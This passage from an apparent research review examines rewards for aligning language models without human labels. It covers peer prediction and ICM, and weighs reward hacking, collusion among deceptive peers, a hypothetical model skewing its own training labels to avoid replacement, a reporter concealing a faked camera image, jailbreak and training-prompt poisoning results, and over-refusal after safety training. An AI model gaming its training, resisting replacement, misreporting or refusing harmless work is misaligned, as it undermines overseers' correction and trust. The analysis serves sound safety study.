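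Regularisation consists mostly of stopping early. The final Mistral and Mixtral models are only six updates away from their base models, and longer training can produce gibberish. So few updates are unlikely to make a model reverse the principles wholesale, but they may still teach it to add a code word, since that changes the text far less than rewriting it to obey the principles.

People also shaped the data by shortening Claude's dialogue principles. They discarded generated responses that began with "I'm sorry" to avoid training the model to be evasive. Even without any code words, SAMI would not make a model harmless by itself, because two of the four dialogue constitutions tell the model to disregard ethics and the law, and training strengthens obedience to those too. Developers get a harmless assistant only if they put the right constitution in the prompt. A model that follows that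 constitution may still say things that aren't true. When asked how to pick a lock, the trained model refused and said lock-picking was illegal in most jurisdictions, which is doubtful for someone opening their own door.

### Probability under another model

If a policy can read its own code, an obvious remedy is to let a different model do the reading. Gorbett and Shirazi drop the principles altogether and reward each token by its log-probability under a frozen verifier from, in most cases, another model family:

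$$r_t = \log \pi_{\text{ver}}(y_t\,|\,x, y_{<t})$$

They call the negative of this quantity cross-model entropy. The verifier was a Gemma model with about four billion effective parameters, and the models being trained had 0.5 to 1.5 billion. Two language models judged the responses to 805 everyday requests. Trained versions of four base or lightly fine-tuned models beat the original versions 55% to 71% of the time. For two models that already had full instruction training, the win rates were 53.3% and 52.5%, which are hard to tell from chance.

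Gorbett and Shirazi say that their method matches direct preference optimisation. OLMo models trained with the two methods had similar win rates against a third model, at 36.2% and 37.6%, but Gorbett and Shirazi's model won only 44.0% of direct comparisons with the other.

Their control experiments are more informative. With an untrained, randomly initialised verifier, a small Qwen model still beat its base version 55.8% of the time. The win rate was 63.0% when the base model served as its own verifier and 70.0% with the best Gemma verifier. An outside model therefore helps, but a good part of the gain doesn't depend on it.

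The expected total reward equals

$$-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ver}}) - H(\pi)$$

so maximising it pulls the policy towards the verifier and also lowers the policy's entropy. Without other constraints, the optimum is to give the verifier's single most probable response to every prompt. Gorbett and Shirazi saw no such collapse but did not run long training. Averaging over tokens adds the temptation to pad, as Zhao and colleagues found when a frozen model scored self-certainty.

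Probable text can also be wrong. In one of the paper's showcase examples, the answer to whether Facebook changed its name begins with "No" but then gives the company's current name as Meta Platforms.

### Predicting what people wrote

Ordinary text provides a reward signal that doesn't depend on another model's judgment. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) has a model reason about what comes next in a document, then rewards it for predicting the next token correctly. According to the paper, there should be little reward hacking because a simple rule checks the prediction.

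Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, reward the improvement in the prediction instead. If the model writes a chain of thought c before the next token xₜ, the reward is

$$r(c) = \log p_\theta(x_t\,|\,x_{<t}, c) - \log \bar p(x_t\,|\,x_{<t})$$

where p̄ is a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without thinking. If thinking raises the probability of the real next token from 0.1 to 0.4, the reward is log 4, or 2 bits. Averaged over the tokens that could follow, this information gain equals the reduction in prediction error, measured as cross-entropy. The model can't simply copy the answer into its thoughts, because it has not yet seen the next token.

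On eight mathematics and science benchmarks, Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 30.3% before RLP and 36.0% after it, compared with 30.9% after ordinary training on the same text. The RLP model still led after later post-training, with 42.5% compared with 39.9%. In another test, RLP reached 43.4%, while ordinary training with the same computing budget and 35 times as much text reached 38.0%.

The most striking result, a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model's rise from 42.8% to 61.3%, is less solid. After identical post-training, the model led the ordinary one by only 2.8 points, and on the science tests, averaged over four sampled answers, it was two points behind. Much of the initial gain probably came from answer-giving habits that post-training teaches anyway.

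Hatamizadeh and colleagues let the no-thinking copy lag behind the policy partly to reduce reward hacking. By their own formulas, though, the copy has no effect on the update. The update depends only on how each thought's reward compares with the group average, and the term with p̄ cancels because it is the same for every thought about a given token. Only the differences in how well the thoughts predict the token remain.

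This makes it harder to gain reward by weakening the baseline, but it doesn't tie the reward to truth. On a forum where most people believe in a conspiracy, the thought that best predicts the next conspiratorial sentence gets the most reward. A thought could also gain reward by guessing likely words without any reasoning. In their tests, the skill seems to transfer to questions with right answers, but they didn't test for honesty or harm.

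### A satisfied reply

Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal*, look at what a user might say next. They wrote sets of ten positive and ten negative replies for each of three qualities: being understandable, being engaging and following instructions. "That makes perfect sense!" is a positive one. A language model stands in for the user, and the score for a response y to a prompt x is

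$$s(y) = \frac{1}{|F^+|}\sum_{f \in F^+} \log p(f|x,y) \;-\; \frac{1}{|F^-|}\sum_{f \in F^-} \log p(f|x,y)$$

where F⁺ and F⁻ are the positive and negative replies. The final score averages the three qualities.

With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the simulated user, this method picked the preferred response 66.4% of the time on average over eight benchmarks. Accuracy fell to 57.5% without the positive replies and to 54.7% without the negative ones, so the difference between the two works better than either alone. The best trained reward model, which used about a million annotated pairs, averaged 76.3%. Scoring each response by its own log-probability under the same Llama model reached only 56.3%. This suggests that cross-model entropy may also be a weak signal of preference, although the verifier and the scoring details differ.

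Zhang and colleagues then used the highest- and lowest-scoring responses as preference pairs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 28.7% to 33.2%, but Qwen2-7B-Instruct's fell from 29.7% to 28.8%. Training the simulated user on 100,000 pieces of written feedback raised Qwen's win rate to 34.3%, but meant relying on annotations again.

A response can make the simulated user more likely to express thanks without being any better. It might agree with the user's mistake, or end with "If you're happy with this, please reply: That makes perfect sense!" Such a request would be easy to filter out, but agreeing with a mistake is harder to filter out because a real user may be just as pleased as the simulated one.

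### Why peers might tell the truth

All of these rewards depend on a trusted reference text or model. Peer prediction is meant to work without one, by scoring each report on how well it predicts someone else's. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) traces the idea to a 2005 paper by Miller and colleagues and notes that it suits questions with no available ground truth, such as personal preferences.

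Suppose a restaurant is equally likely to be good or bad. A diner has a good meal 80% of the time at a good restaurant and 20% of the time at a bad one. After a good meal, a diner should therefore raise the probability that the next diner has a good meal from 50% to 68%. The organiser uses each diner's report to update the prediction of a second diner's report. The first diner is then paid the log of the new probability of the second diner's actual report divided by its old probability.

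If the second diner is honest, an honest report earns an average of 0.68 log₂(0.68/0.5) + 0.32 log₂(0.32/0.5), or 0.096 bits, which is the mutual information between the two meals. A false report makes the organiser predict 32% where the true figure is 68%, and earns −0.296 bits on average. Neither diner gains by lying if the other is honest, so honesty is an equilibrium.

Other equilibria can give higher rewards than honest reporting. If both diners always report a good meal, the organiser's fixed formula gives a reward of log₂(0.68/0.5), or 0.444 bits, every time. This is more than four times the reward for honest reports, although the reports carry no information about the food. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) calls such uninformative equilibria a long-standing concern.

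One solution is to collect reports on many restaurants and measure how much information different people's reports share. If everyone always says "good", the reports are predictable, so they share no information and the payment is zero. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proposes paying each person according to a measure that cannot rise when someone processes their own observation. Adding noise, leaving out detail or always giving one answer can only lose information about what the other person saw.

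However, swapping two labels loses no information. If both diners say "bad" when they mean "good" and vice versa, their reports still share 0.096 bits. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proves that, for a large class of mechanisms, truth-telling can't earn a strictly higher average reward than such relabelling if the mechanism doesn't know the prior probabilities. The model that does the opposite of its principles is another example of this relabelling.

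People may also fail to find the honest equilibrium. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) describes an experiment in which participants were truthful more often when they received a fixed payment than when peer prediction determined their pay. The task took almost no effort, and nobody had told them that honesty was an equilibrium.

### Language models as each other's peers

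Shannon's mutual information is awkward to use as a payment, because no finite sample gives an unbiased estimate of it. Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, replaces it with the determinant of the table of joint reports. For the honest diners, the table is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.34 & 0.16 \\ 0.16 & 0.34 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its determinant is 0.34² − 0.16² = 0.09. If either diner always gives the same answer, the determinant is zero. The payment multiplies determinants from two separate batches of tasks, and for yes-or-no questions four tasks are enough. Honesty then maximises a participant's expected payment whatever the others do. But it doesn't always pay more than lying. A single diner who reverses every report turns both determinants from positive to negative, and their product stays the same.

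*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) rewards three language models this way for judging a fourth model's answers. The method adjusts the judges' answer probabilities over ten rounds without changing any model's parameters. Majority-vote accuracy on MMLU reached 70.7%, compared with 60.0% for the best alternative. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it reached 87.0%, though the strongest judge alone scored 82.9%. On GPQA it was 22.5%, the best of the methods tested but below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

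The proof assumes that the judges' errors are independent given the truth. Chen and colleagues justify this by running the models separately, but models with similar training data can still share a misconception. Two of the three judges were Qwen models or derived from one, and the model they judged was also a Qwen model. The convergence results also assume that the judges stay near a truthful starting policy, so the starting point rules out reversal here, as it does in SAMI.

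For longer answers, a third model can measure how much one answer helps to predict another. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, give participant s the score

$$S_s = \sum_{t}\sum_{j}\left[\log P_j(A_t\,|\,A_s) - \log P_j(A_t)\right]$$

where A_t is participant t's answer and P_j is the probability that expert model j assigns to it. The expert never says which answer is better. Qiu and colleagues argue that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, while a wrong answer is less help in predicting a right one.

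They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers with high and low peer-prediction scores, using an expert with 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth of the policy's size. The second stage recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than direct grading by a model with seven billion parameters. Only one of the four participants that supplied answers was instructed to deceive, so most of the peers were honest.

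A weak expert can be an advantage. Qiu and colleagues compare it to a juror who can't work out the case alone and so depends on the witness, which makes an honest witness much more useful than a lying one. The table shows how scores correlated with whether answers were correct:

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct grading |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
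| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that such correlations are low partly because correctness is a yes-or-no variable, but this doesn't explain the negative ones. With the largest expert, wrong answers scored better on average, whereas under the juror analogy the scores should only have become uninformative. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing an expert by testing several on tasks with known answers, which is sensible but requires some gold labels.

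The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 across mathematical topics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge.

Collusion is also a practical problem. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least two participants were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when two participants were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were. Because the training reward ranks actual scores, a population that starts out mostly deceptive could stay that way through training. Honest answers might also score well merely because they resemble each other. To test this, Qiu and colleagues mixed model families and balanced the numbers of honest and deceptive participants, and small experts still did well.

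Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, avoid token probabilities by asking a language model whether two responses come from the same source, such as two summaries of one document. Their score is the share of genuine pairs the model recognises plus the share of shuffled pairs it rejects, minus one. A model that recognises 85% of the genuine pairs and rejects 75% of the shuffled ones gives a score of 0.60. When the researchers manipulated the responses, the score separated faithful from problematic ones with an area under the curve of 0.70 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. Asking models directly about quality gave 0.54 to 0.67.

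The guarantee covers only changes that a participant makes to its own information. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that it can fail when participants add unhelpful overlap. For example, two summarisers could both copy the document's title and first sentence and then write nonsense, and the critic would still match their summaries every time.

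## Whether a coherent model is an aligned one

Two nonsensical summaries can score as well as two faithful ones if they share enough text. In mathematics, researchers can catch such failures by comparing answers with a key. To use the same rewards to make a model truthful, harmless or faithful to stated principles, developers have to rely on four premises:

1. The base model already represents the concept they want, such as honesty.
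2. The reward favours that concept over the model's other patterns.
3. The model's answers express what it represents.
4. Training doesn't break the link between the reward and the concept.

The argument works only if all four premises are true. Someone who thought each premise 80% likely, given the ones before it, would put the chance that all four are true at about 41%.

### Moral judgements in base models

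The first premise has the best support. Wen and colleagues argue that pretraining already gives a model rich representations of ideas such as helpfulness, so developers only need to draw them out. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei tested this on moral questions in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, using four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their method was ICM, which searches for labels that are consistent and mutually predictable according to a base model.

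A typical claim is "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", which the model labels True or False. On 2,024 claims from Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for every model. When the researchers asked the base models directly, the smaller Llama did little better than chance and the larger one reached about 75%.

They also used ETHICS, a benchmark that groups questions by moral framework. The table gives percent accuracy for the untrained model, then for ICM's labels. A dash marks a result that appears only in a chart.

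| Type of question | Llama 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday morality | 65 → 86 | 67 → 96 | – |
| Duty and justice | about 58 → 80 | – | under 80 → 94 |
| Utilitarian comparisons | 52 → 60 | 49 → 60 | 76 → 82 |

The utilitarian questions ask which of two events is more pleasant. In one pair, a game of hide-and-seek either made a little brother giggle or tired him out enough to nap without whining. The accuracy of the two smaller models stayed close to chance on such pairs.

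Fine-tuning on ICM's labels roughly matched fine-tuning on human labels. But Alizadeh and colleagues describe fine-tuning chat versions of the models on the human labels and base versions on ICM's labels, so the comparison changes both the labels and the type of model. The models may also have seen the ETHICS answers, which have been public since 2020. Wen and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk in their own tests, because nobody outside Meta can inspect Llama's training data, but they point out that the data for their Claude assistant was certainly not in that model's pretraining text.

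Even if memorisation played no part, the premise could still fail, because people disagree about morality and a base model trained on their writing probably represents many moralities. The premise requires the model to represent the one that developers want.

### Whose morality the labels reflect

Norm Bank is meant as a record of what participants thought, not as a standard to follow. ETHICS contains short scenarios written by English-speaking workers in the United States, Canada and Britain, excluding those on which too few people agreed. It also includes some longer cases from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. An accuracy of 96% therefore means that the labels match a consensus among these groups, on questions that were kept because the groups agreed.

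Opposite answers to a contested question can each belong to a coherent set of labels. Suppose a son must take in his elderly parents under one tradition but may refuse under another. ICM would return one set of labels, probably the one more common in the training text, and its score wouldn't show that another existed. Alizadeh and colleagues give disagreement and changing norms as reasons to look beyond human labels, but ICM doesn't settle the disagreement.

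They also measured social bias, using statements that combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people. Base models failed to affirm the right in 12.0% of cases, chat models in 9.9% and ICM in 4.1%. But every statement in the test affirms a right, so a program that marked everything True would make no errors. Giving every claim the same label is also the easiest way to raise mutual predictability. The result would be more convincing if the test included statements that deny a right to some group.

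Another problem is that half of the test consists of claims about the world as it is, such as that a certain group "have the right to defend themselves if accused of a crime". For some groups in some countries that is false, yet the benchmark counts a truthful "False" as bias. All the models made fewer errors when the wording changed to "should have the right". Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that the models have learned people's aspirations against bias, but a simpler explanation is that some of the original statements were untrue.

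### A liar, a misconception and a set of bad values

The second premise is the weakest. In its favour, ICM beat single human annotators at predicting which chatbot response most people preferred. As the example of lying and honesty showed, mutual predictability also excludes many wrong labellings that a consistency rule alone would allow, but it doesn't exclude all of them.

Suppose a drug company's painkiller sometimes damages the liver, and consider three versions of the company's assistant. The first lies consistently about the damage. It denies that trials found any, tells patients with liver disease that they can take the drug, and says the packet needs no warning. The second tries to be accurate but repeats a misconception from its training data, for example that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The third states every fact correctly but recommends whatever sells the most pills,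 on the principle that a customer's health matters only when it affects revenue.

All three assistants can give the same answer in every sample, with high confidence and no contradictions. Anyone who has worked out an assistant's rule can predict each of its answers from the others. A logic solver would also accept their arguments, because the false claim or bad principle enters as a premise. Rewards that measure only coherence therefore can't distinguish any of these assistants from a good one.

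But they aren't equally hard to catch. A lie about a well-documented drug conflicts with many other facts in the training data, so the model may assign it a lower probability than the truth. Gorbett and Shirazi's reward might also expose the liar, because it uses a second model that is unlikely to share the lie. It would be less effective against the knuckle myth, which both models could have learned from similar text. The third assistant is the hardest to catch, because no fact contradicts a value. "Health matters only when it affects revenue" is about as short as "health matters", and equally consistent with everything known about the drug.

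The wording of the prompt and the model's associations with it then separate good values from bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues found that small changes to a prompt altered which feature their unsupervised probes detected, and they saw no principled reason to prefer one wording. Instruction training seems to help somewhat, since the fictional Alice then had to repeat her opinion several times before it interfered with the probes as clearly as it did without that training. Wording alone wasn't enough for the political statements that Canavan and colleagues used, which most methods sorted by political leaning instead of accuracy.

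### Reporting the truth or what a person would believe

A model that represents the truth may still not report it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people choose the sequence whose predicted video looks best. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one might let a thief take the diamond and feed a fake picture to the camera. To predict that video correctly, the system has to account for the fake somewhere in its calculations. The problem is to train a "reporter", an added part of the network that answers questions, to reveal the fake.

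Christiano and colleagues compare two reporters. The direct translator converts the system's own picture of events into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video. Asked whether the diamond is still there, they would answer as follows:

| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
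| Obvious theft | Empty stand | No | No |
| Theft with a faked picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

Developers can only train on cases that people can label, which are the first two rows, and the reporters behave identically on those. If a labeller makes a mistake, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces the mistake. Christiano and colleagues still find it plausible that training would produce the honest reporter, since the system already represents the situation internally and translating that representation may be the most natural way to answer.

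Automatic rewards have the advantage of removing mistaken labels, but they add nothing that favours the truth. A reporter that tells the truth and one that says what a person would say both pass the negation test, because each answers "yes" to "Is the diamond there?" exactly when it answers "no" to "Is the diamond gone?" A base model also learns by predicting what people write, which makes "what a person would say" a likely feature for an unsupervised method to find. The moral benchmarks can't distinguish the two reporters, because their gold labels are crowdworkers' answers and a perfect simulator of those crowdworkers would score 100%.

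One proposed way to tell a truthful model from a human simulator is to ask questions that people can't answer. The simulator should be undecided, while a truthful model that had worked out the answer should be confident. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers the related idea of rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, and gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the system's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose which of the situations a person would consider possible to describe. Its answers would then be varied and definite without being more truthful.

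These counterexamples are thought experiments. They show that a failure is possible, not that it is likely, because Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work even in the worst case. Christiano gave about even odds that such a method exists. In practice, he and his colleagues would combine several techniques with the strongest consistency checks they could find, but they had no good recipe for producing them.

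A model that labels its own training data could also distort the labels on purpose. Suppose a model had acquired the goal of staying in service. It could label responses "more helpful" when they argue against replacing it, and its successor would learn to write more of them. Because the labels would all serve one goal, they would be consistent and easy to predict from one another.

There is almost no evidence that models deliberately game label-free training, mostly because hardly anyone has looked. Canavan and colleagues say their tests don't cover scheming models, which might deliberately interfere with elicitation, and neither do the other experiments described so far. The deceptive answers in the peer-prediction studies came from models that researchers had instructed or trained to deceive. Unplanned gaming is better documented. In the Countdown experiment and in *Reinforcement Learning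 from Meta-Evaluation*, the policy learned through reinforcement learning to exploit weaknesses in its own judgements.

### What training does to refusals and harmful compliance

The main reason to doubt the fourth premise is that long training runs in mathematics have collapsed. Few researchers have checked how the same training affects behaviour, and the most favourable results concern refusals.

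Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, compared refusals with harmful responses to 1,000 jailbreak attempts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average entropy per token was 0.48 for refusals and 1.16 for harmful responses, and three other models showed the same pattern. The researchers then rewarded low entropy on 15,000 unlabelled prompts from a safety dataset. The table shows the percentage of attacks each model resisted, averaged over 20 kinds of attack.

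| Model | Before | Entropy reward | Direct preference optimisation | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.3 | 99.1 | 98.2 | 87.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.6 | 100.0 | 98.1 | 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7 | 98.7 | 97.5 | 93.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8 | 99.9 | 96.0 | 90.4 |

Scores in mathematics and coding mostly held steady or rose. Random rewards, a control that many mathematics studies lack, changed resistance by less than one point, while rewarding high entropy cut it to 72.1% on the larger Llama model. The entropy signal itself therefore clearly matters here.

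All four models had already had safety training, which relied on human effort, and Shen and colleagues attribute the low entropy of refusals to repeated practice during that training. "I can't help with that" is a stock phrase, and stock phrases have low entropy whether or not they are appropriate. The same reward could strengthen compliance in a model whose stock response was "Sure, here's how". Scores on ToxiGen, a test of recognising hate speech, rose by less than one point, which suggests that training on this reward reinforced refusing more than it improved judgement about harm.

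When trained with a tenth of the usual KL coefficient, the larger Llama model resisted 99.7% of attacks but lost 5.6 points on a set of hard reasoning tasks. Qwen2.5-7B occasionally refused harmless questions as training went on, and Shen and colleagues recommend stopping early or adjusting the penalty. Their main results don't include how often the finished models refused harmless requests, which is the obvious side effect to measure. The defence is also weaker against attackers who adapt to the model, and one such attack still succeeded 11% to 29% of the time on the Qwen models.

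Majority voting has been studied less. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (March 2026) knew of no earlier study that measured both safety and reasoning when harmful prompts enter majority-vote training. They trained five small Llama and Qwen chat models with majority-vote rewards on AMC competition problems. Training on mathematics alone had little effect on how often the models complied with harmful requests. The success rate of attacks changed by six percentage points or less in 14 of 15 combinations of model and attack set, and fell from 35% to 5% in the other.

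Results changed when other prompts entered the mix. Khattar and colleagues added 50 ordinary instructions from a public dataset to the mathematics problems, and attacks became more successful on every model:

| Model | Attack success before (%) | Attack success after (%) | AMC accuracy, maths only (%) | AMC accuracy, with instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 27 | 38 | 14.8 | 14.4 |
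| Qwen 1.5B | 22 | 25 | 37.7 | 33.7 |
| Llama 1B | 9 | 22 | 11.0 | 6.2 |
| Llama 3B | 4 | 20 | 31.5 | 16.9 |
| Llama 8B | 1 | 3 | 11.0 | 9.5 |

The paper suggests that training rewarded the models for following instructions in general, including harmful ones. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the smaller differences may be noise. The paper also gives Llama 8B's accuracy after training on mathematics alone as 11.0% in one place and 14.0% in another.

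When Khattar and colleagues added jailbreak prompts instead, most models became safer. They conclude that training amplifies whatever a model already tends to do, but their results only partly support this. In three cases, attacks initially succeeded more than half the time. The success rate then rose from 82% to 94% in one, barely changed in another, and fell from 74% to zero in the third.

The way they count votes explains this better than their conclusion does. The program treats the last token of each response as its "answer". Suppose 47 of 64 responses comply with a harmful request and each ends differently, while the other 17 refuse and all end in "sorry". The refusals win the vote with about a quarter of the responses. The reward therefore favours responses that share the same last token, and these models became safer because refusals happen to end alike.

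The same process also damaged the models' reasoning. Models trained on a mix of mathematics and jailbreak prompts scored 1.5 to 14 points lower on AMC than models trained on mathematics alone. One model often answered "This is a classic problem, and the answer is 0" whether or not that was right. An attacker who can choose some of the training prompts can do more damage. In one such experiment, attacks on Llama 8B went from almost never working to succeeding 45% of the time. A filter that gave a reward only when the winning answer was a number prevented the problem caused by ordinary mixing in one model, but it did not stop the deliberate attack.

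Shen and colleagues kept a KL penalty and trained only on safety prompts. Khattar and colleagues used no penalty and trained on a mix of prompts, as a deployed system that learned from its users would have to. The second study's results are the better guide to such a system, though the largest model had only eight billion parameters.

There is even less evidence on honesty. ICM's high score on TruthfulQA relied on a consistency rule that used the gold labels. In Kim and colleagues' experiments with synthetic feedback, honesty fell slightly while helpfulness and harmlessness rose.

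### Principles and audits

Defenders of these methods propose to keep people involved. In Wen and colleagues' plan, people write the constitution and check how the model interprets it, and ICM only does the labelling. Reading a sample of labels takes much less work than producing all of them. If 2% of the labels follow some bad pattern, a random sample of 150 will include at least one of them 95% of the time.

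People could also choose between coherent alternatives. If the model's labels might follow accuracy, political leaning or popular opinion, a dozen questions on which these differ would be enough to tell which one ICM had found. The automatic method would still do most of the labelling, and people would supply the small amount of information that coherence can't. This is the strongest argument for using these rewards in alignment, and it answers much of the objection from underdetermination.

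Auditing a sample works less well for rare failures. If only one label in 10,000 is bad, a sample of 150 has about a 1.5% chance of including it. The auditor also has to recognise the error. The human simulator differs from the truthful reporter only where people are mistaken, so an audit by those same people would miss every difference, however large the sample. Canavan and colleagues give the example of a method meant to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways that people wouldn't notice. Nobody could test it on real cases, and its failures might stay hidden until they caused serious harm.

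Human labels have the same blind spot, so the problem isn't unique to automatic methods. Canavan and colleagues cite research in which training on human feedback made models more convincing without making them more accurate. Preference data can also teach bias. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested 16 reward models and found that 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and 12 preferred occupational ones, while none preferred the opposite. Five leading models scored 0.88 to 0.95 at choosing the more moral action in short stories, so a general lack of social understanding probably isn't the cause. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) also found stereotypes, though they varied between reward models. Some preference datasets include AI judgements, so the bias may not all come from people.

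Human labels and coherence scores tend to fail in different ways, as Lambert's rule of thumb about noise and bias suggests. Many of the annotators' individual mistakes cancel out in a large dataset, although a shared weakness for flattery does not. Human labels also carry information about what people want, which coherence alone doesn't supply. A pharmacist who knows about the liver damage can mark the lying assistant's answers as wrong, which counts against the lie, whereas a coherence score would keep rewarding it. On questions beyond the pharmacist's knowledge, neither source can identify the lie. Where people can judge the answers, developers could compare the two sets of labels and audit the disagreements first.
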